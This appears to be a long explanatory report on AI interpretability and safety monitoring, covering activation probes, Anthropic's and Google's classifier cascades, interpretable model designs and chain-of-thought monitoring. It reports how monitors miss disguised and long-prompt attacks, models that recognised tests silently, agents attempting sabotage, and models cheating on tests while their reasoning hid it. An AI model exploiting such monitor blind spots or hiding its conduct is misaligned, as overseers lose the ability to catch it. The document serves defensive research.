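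In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), two analysts at Barclays, measured how much accuracy a monitor loses by using readable features. Their monitor reads an AI agent's activations just before each step, turns them into features and applies two probes. One predicts whether the step requires a tool, and the other rates the risk of using it. They propose that an operator could then allow the action, hold it for review or block it.

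On GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the feature-based probe was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a probe on the raw activations. On Google's Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 71.4% and 81.0%. The feature-based probe is less accurate, but it lets a reviewer see which features triggered an alert. These features are not always informative. On Gemma, the strongest features for risk concerned passwords and logins, which makes sense, but the top five on GPT-OSS included one labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges".

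The risk probe's 90.3% accuracy on GPT-OSS is only slightly better than the 88.8% a monitor would have scored if it labeled every call low-risk, because 876 of the 987 tool calls in the test were low-risk. The probe caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and rated 17 of the remaining 20 as low-risk.

Tatsat and Shater also set the most important features to zero and ran the probe again. On GPT-OSS, removing ten features reversed four of ten decisions. This shows that the probe depends on those features, but the model might not. Testing whether the model does requires changing its activations while it runs, as *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) does for features linked to unnecessary tool use. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) calls the bank's monitor a "research setup", so the monitor does not yet provide evidence from production.

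Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, and interpreting them requires no dictionary or labelled examples. In open models, selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers.

### Circuit tracing

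Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the chain of internal steps that led to an output. Its main test is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then copies one activation from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation carried information about the country. Testing every layer of a 32-layer model at 20 token positions takes 640 patched runs.

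Unlike the other readings, patching shows cause and effect, but only for the prompts the researcher tried. It is also slow, and Anthropic's study of how Claude does addition took hours of human work. These limits make patching suited to investigating a failure or auditing a model before release.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer auditing method that explains activations in plain text. One copy of the model is trained to describe an activation in words, and a second copy is trained to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente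 and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. The method takes too much computation to run continuously. If each description were 100 tokens long, describing every token of a reply would require generating roughly 100 times as many tokens as the reply contains.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced Google DeepMind's change of direction in December 2025. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team now favours work likely to help safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent. Both companies already run probes, the interpretability method that needs the least compute, on live traffic.

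### Anthropic's first safety classifiers

A guard classifier is a separate model that screens the inputs or outputs of the main one. In 2025, Anthropic introduced guard classifiers to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It called them Constitutional Classifiers because their synthetic training examples came from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is and isn't allowed. One classifier checked prompts and another checked replies.

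According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation of these classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. But they also increased computation by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, which would be 3,800 more refusals a day on a service that receives a million harmless requests daily.

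Judging prompts and replies separately also missed exchanges that look harmful only when the two are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fixed much of this problem with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply against the prompt while the model is still writing. Testers then found serious failures about half as often per attempt. But checking replies now required a larger model, so the exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the two separate classifiers it replaced.

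### What a cascade saves

Almost all requests are harmless, so it is wasteful to give each one the most expensive check. In a cascade, a cheap first stage sees everything and passes only suspicious cases to a stronger second stage. The average cost per request is

C = c₁ + p·c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and p is now the share of requests that the first stage escalates. The first stage can afford many false alarms, because each one costs some computation and a short delay but doesn't cause a refusal.

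Cunningham, Wei and colleagues began with a small language model as the first stage. It cost about a third as much as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. Setting c₂ to 1 gives

C = 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433.

The first stage's share is 0.333 ÷ 0.433 = 77%, matching the reported figure. The cascade cost less than half as much as sending everything to the second stage, but most of that cost came from checking ordinary requests.

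The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. Some of this reduction came from a newer model and better software, which had already cut the second stage's compute by a factor of three. The cascade itself reduced compute by a factor of 2.3, and multiplying the two gives 6.9. The gap between 6.9 and 5.4 suggests that the published inputs are rounded or that the cascade uses compute the formula leaves out.

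The first stage used 77% of the compute, so the best way to save more was to reduce that stage's share. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had compared ways to do this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). They assumed that a separate classifier would use 25% as much compute as the guarded model, a retrained copy of the model's last layer 4.25%, and a probe 0.1%. These figures are illustrative because the true ones are confidential. The retrained layer detected harmful prompts slightly better than the separate classifier, and the better probes matched a classifier 2% of the guarded model's size. Using either a retrained layer or a probe as the first stage of a cascade cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

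### Putting a probe in front

In the final system, a probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two scores, before σ turns them into probabilities:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe uses so little compute that c₁ is practically zero, which leaves C = 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.433 and matches the eightfold reduction in compute that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report over the earlier cascade. Combined with the earlier factor of 5.4, this means the system uses less than a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier does.

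We can check this against the overhead that Anthropic gives. The first system added about 23%, the exchange classifier cost 1.5 times as much, and the probe reduced that by a factor of 40:

23% × 1.5 ÷ 40 = 0.86%.

Anthropic's figure is roughly 1%, for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage to a cheaper model.

The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score each token as it appears. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, and they averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token would not trigger an alarm. Both changes made the probe better at detecting jailbreaks, as did reading every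 layer.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, the probe did better than the small first-stage model and nearly matched the Haiku classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, because the probe and the classifier shared fewer errors. The probe therefore improved detection and reduced the compute needed.

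| System | Computation (old pair = 100) | Serious failures found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small model first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe system's main improvement is its lower cost. Most of the reduction in refusals came earlier, as the last column shows. Anthropic compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of its first system, but a later version of the old design had already reached 0.073%, and the two designs before the probe system refused slightly less than it does.

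### How well the defence held

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system, they found one serious failure, a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak, defined here as a method that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

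These results are encouraging, but one failure is too few to estimate a rate. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is above the old pair's rate of 0.019. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between systems. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Automation is reducing the human work needed to find attacks. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it has built an automated attack system and met its goal of matching or exceeding what all its paid testers can find together. A well-funded attacker could presumably build something similar, so the number of human hours needed to find an attack will become a weaker guide to security.

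A cascade also fails if an attacker can make a request look harmless to the first stage, because the request then never reaches the stronger classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned about this in 2025, before anyone had tested their probes against attackers. Anthropic now argues that a model's internal state is much harder to manipulate than its output, which would make a probe a good first stage, but Google DeepMind's results are less reassuring.

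### Probes in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well overall as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The comparison weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This work informed the probes that Google now runs in its public Gemini models.

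Scores vary widely between kinds of input, which the overall score doesn't show. Except in the third row, the probes in the table were trained only on short prompts.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 14% | 99% | 63% | 48% | 0.5% |
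| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 43% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 36% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 9% | 3% | 26% | 42% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 0.7% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over every token. If each token of a harmful request scores +5 and every other token scores −5, a harmful request of 1,000 tokens averages +5 by itself. Inside a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average falls to −4.99 and the probe misses the request.

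Taking the highest score instead of the average causes false alarms, because a very long prompt will usually contain some harmless token with a high score. One probe of this kind caught all the long-prompt attacks but also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but a long prompt can still dilute its score. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which avoids most of the missed attacks and false alarms. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

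The selected probe missed twice as many disguised attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. This is evidence against the idea that internal states are hard to fool, at least for this probe and subject. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

A cascade helps with some of these errors. Sending the 8% of requests with the least confident probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. A cascade also outperformed Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which by the cascade formula means escalating at most about 2% of requests.

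The second stage also matters because real attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. The selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of short ordinary prompts. In a million requests, it would catch about 91 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 7,000 harmless ones. Refusing everything it flagged would therefore block roughly 77 harmless requests for every harmful one.

### What a clean reading means

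When a probe finds nothing, the odds that the request is harmful fall by a factor that depends on its error rates:

odds after = odds before × miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate).

A clean reading from the selected probe divides the odds of an attack by about 12 for short attacks, but by only 2.3 for disguised ones, if the false-alarm rate is the same. For attacks in very long prompts, a clean reading from the simple averaging probe leaves the odds almost unchanged. An operator who knows only the first figure would trust a clean reading far too much in the other two cases.

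Tatsat and Shater tested Barclays' monitor on a second collection of tasks without retraining it. The probe for tool need agreed with the correct answer 88% of the time on GPT-OSS, but the risk probe's agreement fell to 47%. In one trading task, the risk probe rated all five steps high-risk, including a simple look-up of account information. The two collections define risk somewhat differently, which probably explains part of the drop. A bank that connected an agent to new tools would face the same problem.

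The other methods can't prove absence either. A sparse autoencoder can only detect features in its dictionary, and a lens can only show what a vocabulary token can express. Circuit tracing covers only the paths a researcher thought to test.

Sending a random 1% of the requests a probe marks as clean to the second stage would probably not reveal the attacks the probe misses. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the selected probe would miss about nine short attacks in a million requests, and the sample would probably contain none of them.

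## How much performance does a model lose when it is built to be understood?

Probes and sparse autoencoders can miss things partly because nobody trained the underlying model to be readable. Many researchers have assumed that an inherently interpretable model, one built to be readable from the start, must perform worse. Cynthia Rudin disputed this in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*.

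Rudin argued that an explanation added to a finished model, if simpler than the model, must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. A judge or doctor usually can't tell which cases are wrong. Rudin also argued that the supposed loss of accuracy from using a model people can understand is often a myth. For many problems, many different models fit the data about equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes one that people can understand. For example, a few rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts. People who can read a model can also spot and correct mistakes in the data, which may make the next version more accurate.

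Requiring a model to be interpretable can raise or lower its accuracy, as *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) explains. The requirement rules out some candidate models, so the best one left can't fit the training data better than the best of the full set. It may still do better on new cases if the excluded models would have fitted noise. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), whether there is a trade-off depends on whether any of the accurate models is interpretable.

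### From tables to text

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, a link that *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) also makes. In a table of defendants, every column has a meaning, and the output is a single yes or no. In the text of a hospital record, "discharge" can mean going home or fluid from a wound, depending on context. A 400-token summary also requires 400 choices, each from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Nobody has found a short list of rules that can produce such a summary, so designers start with a transformer and constrain it. This makes only parts of the model readable, which is much less than Rudin asked for.

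Classifying text is an intermediate case, because the input is text but the output is one label. In *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, Kenny and Shah (2024) forced classifiers built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, to use features that people had defined. Performance fell by an average of 7.34 percentage points over two datasets. In a pilot with eight insurance adjusters, the model's help still made them faster and their confidence more appropriate than without AI help. The sample is very small, and Kenny and Shah report no significance test for the pooled gains. The comparison also does not show whether the more accurate, opaque classifier would have helped them more.

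The loss isn't inevitable. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) report that their interpretable model was almost as accurate at classification as an ordinary one and took slightly longer to train. They generated their concepts automatically, which may have produced features better suited to each task than the human-defined ones Kenny and Shah used.

Sometimes a model keeps its performance because the constraint barely changed it. In *First Experiments with Localist Language Models*, Diederich (2025) used an adjustable penalty to make attention concentrate on fewer positions in the text. In a two-layer model, the strongest penalty cut the effective number of positions from about 145 to 41 and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 4.66 to 8.51. The middle setting that Diederich recommends had a perplexity of 4.65,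 but attention still covered about 141 positions, so the model was hardly any easier to understand than the unconstrained one.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, which makes the computation hard to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI with very few of these connections. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

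The models complete Python code. To measure how readable the models are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they froze as many parts of the model as they could at their average activation while keeping the model good at the task. The remaining connections form the circuit for that task. At equal loss (the logarithm of perplexity), these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models, which have few or no zero weights.

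The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another identifies its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The model can do the task with everything outside the circuit frozen, but does badly without the circuit.

Another circuit counts open brackets by averaging over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the count and cause errors, much as long prompts dilute an averaging probe's score. The model did make these errors, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the researchers had understood the mechanism, but each of the three circuits they explained took about a day of a researcher's work.

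In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, so scale improves the best available trade-off between the two. More training text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues have not yet kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

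Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an equally capable dense one, mainly because graphics chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second in those units and about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. When the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip has to multiply mostly zeros or use its slower units. Better software would help, but they argue that even purpose-built chips could not close the gap, because the wiring needed to deliver each weight separately takes up space.

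The hospital summary from earlier costs 17.6 cents with Claude Fable 5.2. If an equally capable sparse model existed and its price were proportional to its compute, the same summary would cost between $17.60 and $176.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways to address the inefficiency of training sparse models. One is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models, and the other is to find more efficient ways to train interpretable ones. Gao and colleagues took a first step toward extraction by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they edited the sparse model's activations to change the quotation-mark type and mapped the edit to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A test on a different task had a weaker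 effect.

### A fixed dictionary in every layer

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) looked for a more efficient way to train interpretable transformers. Their ParityTransformer has ordinary dense weights but sparse activations. Every layer contains its own version of a sparse autoencoder, and the step after attention receives only what the active features contain. Attention still takes ordinary activations as input.

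A learned dictionary would make this expensive. With a million features and activations of 2,048 numbers, it would take about four gigabytes per layer, and the chip would have to keep fetching parts of it from memory. The ParityTransformer instead calculates each feature's direction from the feature's index number with a fixed hash:

direction of feature i = (1 ÷ √d) × signs(M × bits of i).

Here d is the length of the activation list, and each row of the fixed table M selects some of the index's binary digits. The sign is plus if the selected digits include an even number of ones, and minus if the number is odd. For example, the index 6 is 110 in binary. A row that selects the first two digits gives a plus because both are ones, while a row that selects the first and third gives a minus because only the first is a one.

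Features interfere with each other if their directions are too similar. Mack and colleagues chose M so that the overlap between any two directions is at most 2/√d + 1/d. For d = 2,048, this limit is about 0.045, where 1 would mean identical directions. To find the active features, the software scores a small top level of the dictionary, keeps the best candidates, and then scores only the features linked to them.

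The largest ParityTransformer has 1.3 billion weights, about the size of the largest GPT-2 model from 2019. It trained on 20 billion tokens, while a dense model reached almost the same loss after three billion. Mack and colleagues estimate that it took 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense model of similar ability. It also slightly beat the dense model on three language tests, but only because the dense model had stopped training so early. With equal training, the dense model would presumably have scored higher.

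The ParityTransformer's features detected concepts at least as well as those from sparse autoencoders on a dense model, and they worked better for steering. But the features are unlabeled, so someone has to work out what each one responds to. Training goals meant to make the features more selective also lowered the model's accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage from 31.1% to 26.4%.

### Concept bottlenecks

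Developers of a concept bottleneck model name its concepts before training it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes one such model, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion model, which fills in blocks of masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. Guide Labs first used language models to build a library of 33,732 concepts and label about 1.5 trillion tokens of training text with them.

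A module between the last layer and the output splits the final activations h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + leftover.

Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1 and a learned direction. The last step is linear, so the score of a token y splits in the same way:

score of y = sum of (strength × direction·W_y) over all concepts + leftover·W_y,

where W_y is the row of the output matrix for that token. Anyone can therefore read off how much each concept added to the score.

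Suppose the hospital summariser is about to write how often a patient takes methotrexate, an arthritis drug that can kill a patient who takes the weekly dose every day. The scores in this example are invented.

| Part of the score | "weekly" | "daily" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concept: arthritis treatment | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Named concept: dosing instructions | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.7 | 0.8 |
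| Leftover | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Total | 4.3 | 4.5 |

If "arthritis treatment" has a strength of 0.5 and its direction is worth 4 points to "weekly" and 3 to "daily", it adds 2.0 points to "weekly" and 1.5 to "daily". But the model prefers "daily", which is wrong.

The module takes up only 4% of Steerling-8B's weights. The main training run used 320 chips for 21 days, or about 161,000 chip-hours, not counting the labelling of the text. On average, the model came within about 10% of the benchmark scores of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The models also differ in training text and design, so this gap doesn't show how much performance was lost to interpretability. Steerling's training text contained little maths and code, for example, and an overly aggressive masking schedule lowered some of its scores.

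A better test is to train the same model with and without the module, which Guide Labs did at smaller sizes over a 1,000-fold range of compute. The module only slightly changed how fast loss fell as compute grew, and Guide Labs concludes that the performance lost to interpretability doesn't increase with scale. The fits behind this conclusion are rather weak. The module accounts for 89% of the weights in a ten-million-weight model, so the smallest interpretable models do badly and improvement with scale looks faster than it is, as Guide Labs acknowledges. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, while the best fit had predicted 2.61, which makes its perplexity about 12% higher than predicted. The module probably reduces performance only modestly at eight billion weights, but any estimate for much larger models is an extrapolation.

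### What the leftover part can hide

The leftover is what remains of h after subtracting the concepts, so the concepts and the leftover always add up to h, even when the concepts explain little. Guide Labs randomly removes the leftover during training to discourage the model from relying on it. In the finished model, concepts supplied 87.6% of a token's score on average.

An average like that can hide cases where the leftover changes the answer. In the methotrexate example, the leftover is only 13% of the score for "daily", but without it "weekly" would score higher, 4.2 to 3.9. A doctor who read the list of concepts would find nothing to explain the mistake. The 87.6% also includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one.

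Guide Labs tried removing the leftover, but the model became so much less capable that they kept it. The leftover evidently helps the model in ways that nobody can name. Other concept models let some information bypass the concepts for the same reason. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) notes that this improves performance, but that its effect on interpretability still needs study. An operator could at least have software recompute each choice without the leftover and flag the tokens that change. This would take very little computation.

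The exact breakdown also covers only the model's last step. It can show that "dosing instructions" was active, but the layers that made it active are as opaque as in any other transformer. A circuit in a weight-sparse model runs from input to output, although so far only for very simple tasks.

### Whether the labels are right

A concept's name can be misleading even when its share of the score is exact. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The arithmetic would correctly predict the effect of changing the concept, but a reader would not know that gender had played a part. Training against labelled text reduces this leakage but does not rule it out.

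To check the names, Guide Labs showed nine people the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. Raters then compared names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5 for fit, while names written by people averaged 3.50 and the names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72.

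These results suggest that the names fit the labelled text, but the model might still use a concept differently. In a separate test, a language model rated how well the tokens that each concept makes more likely in Steerling-8B matched the concept's name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. That seems high enough for the names to suggest where to look after an error, but too low for them to be the only evidence of why it happened. Neither test would necessarily detect leakage, since a concept can promote words that match its name and still carry other information.

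### Whether editing a concept gives control

Named concepts should make a model easier to steer, because the developer doesn't have to estimate a direction afterwards. Guide Labs tested this on 72 concepts, using a version of Steerling-8B from late in its main training run. A language model scored the generated text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined (harmonic mean) |
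|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering with the model's own concept | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced much worse text. Guide Labs says this is partly because training had never included steering. Later training may therefore have narrowed the gap.

Steering isn't exact, even though the breakdown of scores is, because Guide Labs adds the concept's direction in earlier layers, and later layers transform it in ways the formula doesn't cover. Each changed token also affects the tokens that follow.

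If a concept lowers a token's score, suppressing the concept by subtracting it raises that score. When Guide Labs suppressed a concept for academic and commercial publishing this way, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. They fixed this by subtracting only the concept's positive contributions to token scores.

Control is more direct in a classifier, where no further text depends on the output. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a restaurant review praised the lobster but complained about the price. Deleting the concept "overpriced" changed the model's classification from negative to positive. For text generation, they needed an extra stage of training to make steering work well, and they showed that the same kind of edit can push a model towards harmful output. An operator who controls a model through its concepts therefore has to restrict who can change them.

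## Does written reasoning make a model transparent, and what does it cost?

Steerling-8B and the weight-sparse transformers are far less capable than the strongest commercial models. The commercial models are opaque inside, but most of them write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It seems to be the easiest form of interpretability to use, because reading it takes no probe or dictionary. However, the model has to generate every word, and the text may leave out what decided the answer.

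### Why reasoning text can inform a monitor

A transformer can only do a limited amount of sequential work before it writes a token. In Llama 3 8B, each layer can use information from earlier tokens, but only what the layers below it have computed, so a chain of calculation passes through at most 32 layers. Once the model writes an intermediate result, that token goes in at the first layer, and all 32 layers can build on it. With 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the chain can be up to 128,000 layers long. A model therefore has to write out some of its working when a problem is hard enough.

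The way models are trained is another reason to read their written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer without directly judging the reasoning. The reasoning may therefore contain things the model has learned in training to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Reasoning text can improve monitorability a great deal. In one test, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used Astra to monitor 263 records of AI agents, some of which had attempted sabotage. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, Astra caught 54% of the sabotage from the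 agents' actions alone and 99% when it could also read their reasoning. By the formula for clean readings used earlier for probes, finding nothing in the actions divides the odds of sabotage by about 2, while finding nothing in the actions or the reasoning divides them by almost 100. The test doesn't measure how readable Astra's own reasoning is, because Astra was the monitor.

### The price of reasoning

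Vendors generally charge for reasoning tokens as output, even if the customer cannot read them. The table shows the price of a 200-token answer with and without 4,000 tokens of reasoning, at Claude Fable 5.2's list price and excluding the prompt.

| Item | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 200 output | 0.8 cents |
| Answer with reasoning | 4,200 output | 16.8 cents |
| Monitor that reads both, same model | 4,200 input | 3.4 cents |
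| Answer, reasoning and monitor | | 20.2 cents |

The reasoning makes the answer 21 times as expensive, and the monitor adds another 20% to that. If the monitor writes 500 tokens of its own reasoning before its verdict, that adds another 2 cents.

When the prompt is long, monitoring can cost more than the reasoning it checks. The hospital summary from earlier cost 17.6 cents, nearly all of it for reading the record. Reasoning adds 16 cents, bringing the total to 33.6 cents. A monitor can't recognise a missing allergy without the record, so it has to read 24,400 tokens, which costs another 19.5 cents.

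The delay may matter more than the money. A lone user of Llama 3 8B could get at most 125 tokens a second. At that speed, the answer alone takes 1.6 seconds and the answer with reasoning takes 34 seconds. Thirty-four seconds is about as long as the doctor can wait, and probably too long for the turbine technician.

Reading the text takes very little energy on an operator's own hardware. Ruf and Detyniecki found that writing a token takes 850 times as much energy as reading one, so a monitor of the same size can read all 4,200 tokens with the energy it would use to write about five.

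### More reasoning or a larger model

An operator can often get similar answers from a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons at length. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), OpenAI researchers compared these options and found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. When the two models were equally capable, the smaller one, which reasoned longer, was easier to monitor but used more computation overall.

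A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token, and one with eight billion needs about 16 billion. If the large model writes 500 tokens, it uses 70 trillion operations. The small model uses fewer operations only if it writes fewer than 4,375 tokens. If it needs 6,000, the small model is still the more readable option, but it takes 37% more computation and the user waits for twelve times as many tokens. Because it needs only about a ninth of the memory, it may still suit a device with little memory when a slower response is acceptable.

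A newer model can be harder to monitor than its predecessor even when it writes the same amount of reasoning. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by The Stack, Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models and scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. An operator who upgraded from Sol to Astra and kept the same reasoning budget would therefore lose some transparency.

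### Why reasoning text can mislead

Claude's claim that it carried the 1 was plausible but false, and a model's written reasoning can be too. The usual explanation is that the model computes its answer internally, then writes a justification. If so, the problem would mostly affect easy questions, because the model needs the text to answer hard ones.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows that written reasoning can leave out an important influence on the answer even when the model needs that reasoning to answer a hard question. It tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families on tasks that needed written reasoning to different degrees. On a difficult medical diagnosis task where the models did need it, the patient's sex strongly influenced the diagnosis, but the reasoning almost never mentioned this. This could happen even if every written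 step contributed to the answer, because the patient's sex may affect which steps the model writes. A doctor reading a sensible argument for the diagnosis could not tell that the model would have argued differently for a patient of the other sex.

A hospital can find this kind of influence by changing the patient's sex in the record and comparing the answers. Models sample their replies, so each version needs many runs. Twenty runs of each version would cost $6.72 at 16.8 cents a run, excluding prompts, and would reveal only a large difference. A hospital could afford this for an audit of selected cases, but not for every patient.

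Models also leave their own actions out of their reasoning. The Decoder reports that models AISI caught cheating in cybersecurity tests rarely flagged it in their reasoning and, when asked afterwards, described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Reasoning that looks innocent can also make a monitor miss bad behaviour it might otherwise have caught, as Brodsky (2026) describes in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*.

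### What happens when developers shorten the reasoning

Reasoning takes a lot of compute, so developers have found many ways to shorten it. They usually check that the model still gets maths problems right. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether it also stays safe and honest. The paper compared each model that had been changed to reason more briefly with its original version, using the same prompts and always taking the most probable token.

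They sent the models 400 harmful requests and had a guard classifier judge the replies. They also gave the more capable models 176 harmful tasks that required tools. They tested whether the models recognised when the supplied text could not answer a question, as a truthful model should, and asked general knowledge questions in 29 languages. The widest comparison used Qwen3-8B.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmful tool tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognised | Multilingual accuracy |
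|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| L1, trained to reason to a set length | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| "Be concise." added to the prompt | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| TokenSkip, which drops tokens from the reasoning | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% |
| Preference training that includes safety | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 65.6% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose L1 over TokenSkip and end up with the less safe model. On another model, with 1.5 billion weights, L1 hardly affected safety, but the model recognised only 34.6% of unanswerable questions, down from 51.0%.

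Zeng and colleagues developed the method in the last row to show that shortening can preserve trustworthiness. It trains the model to prefer some replies over others, taking safety into account, and it cut reasoning by 19.3% on reasoning tests. They also give each method an efficiency score for each test:

E = (new score ÷ original score)² × √(original length ÷ new length).

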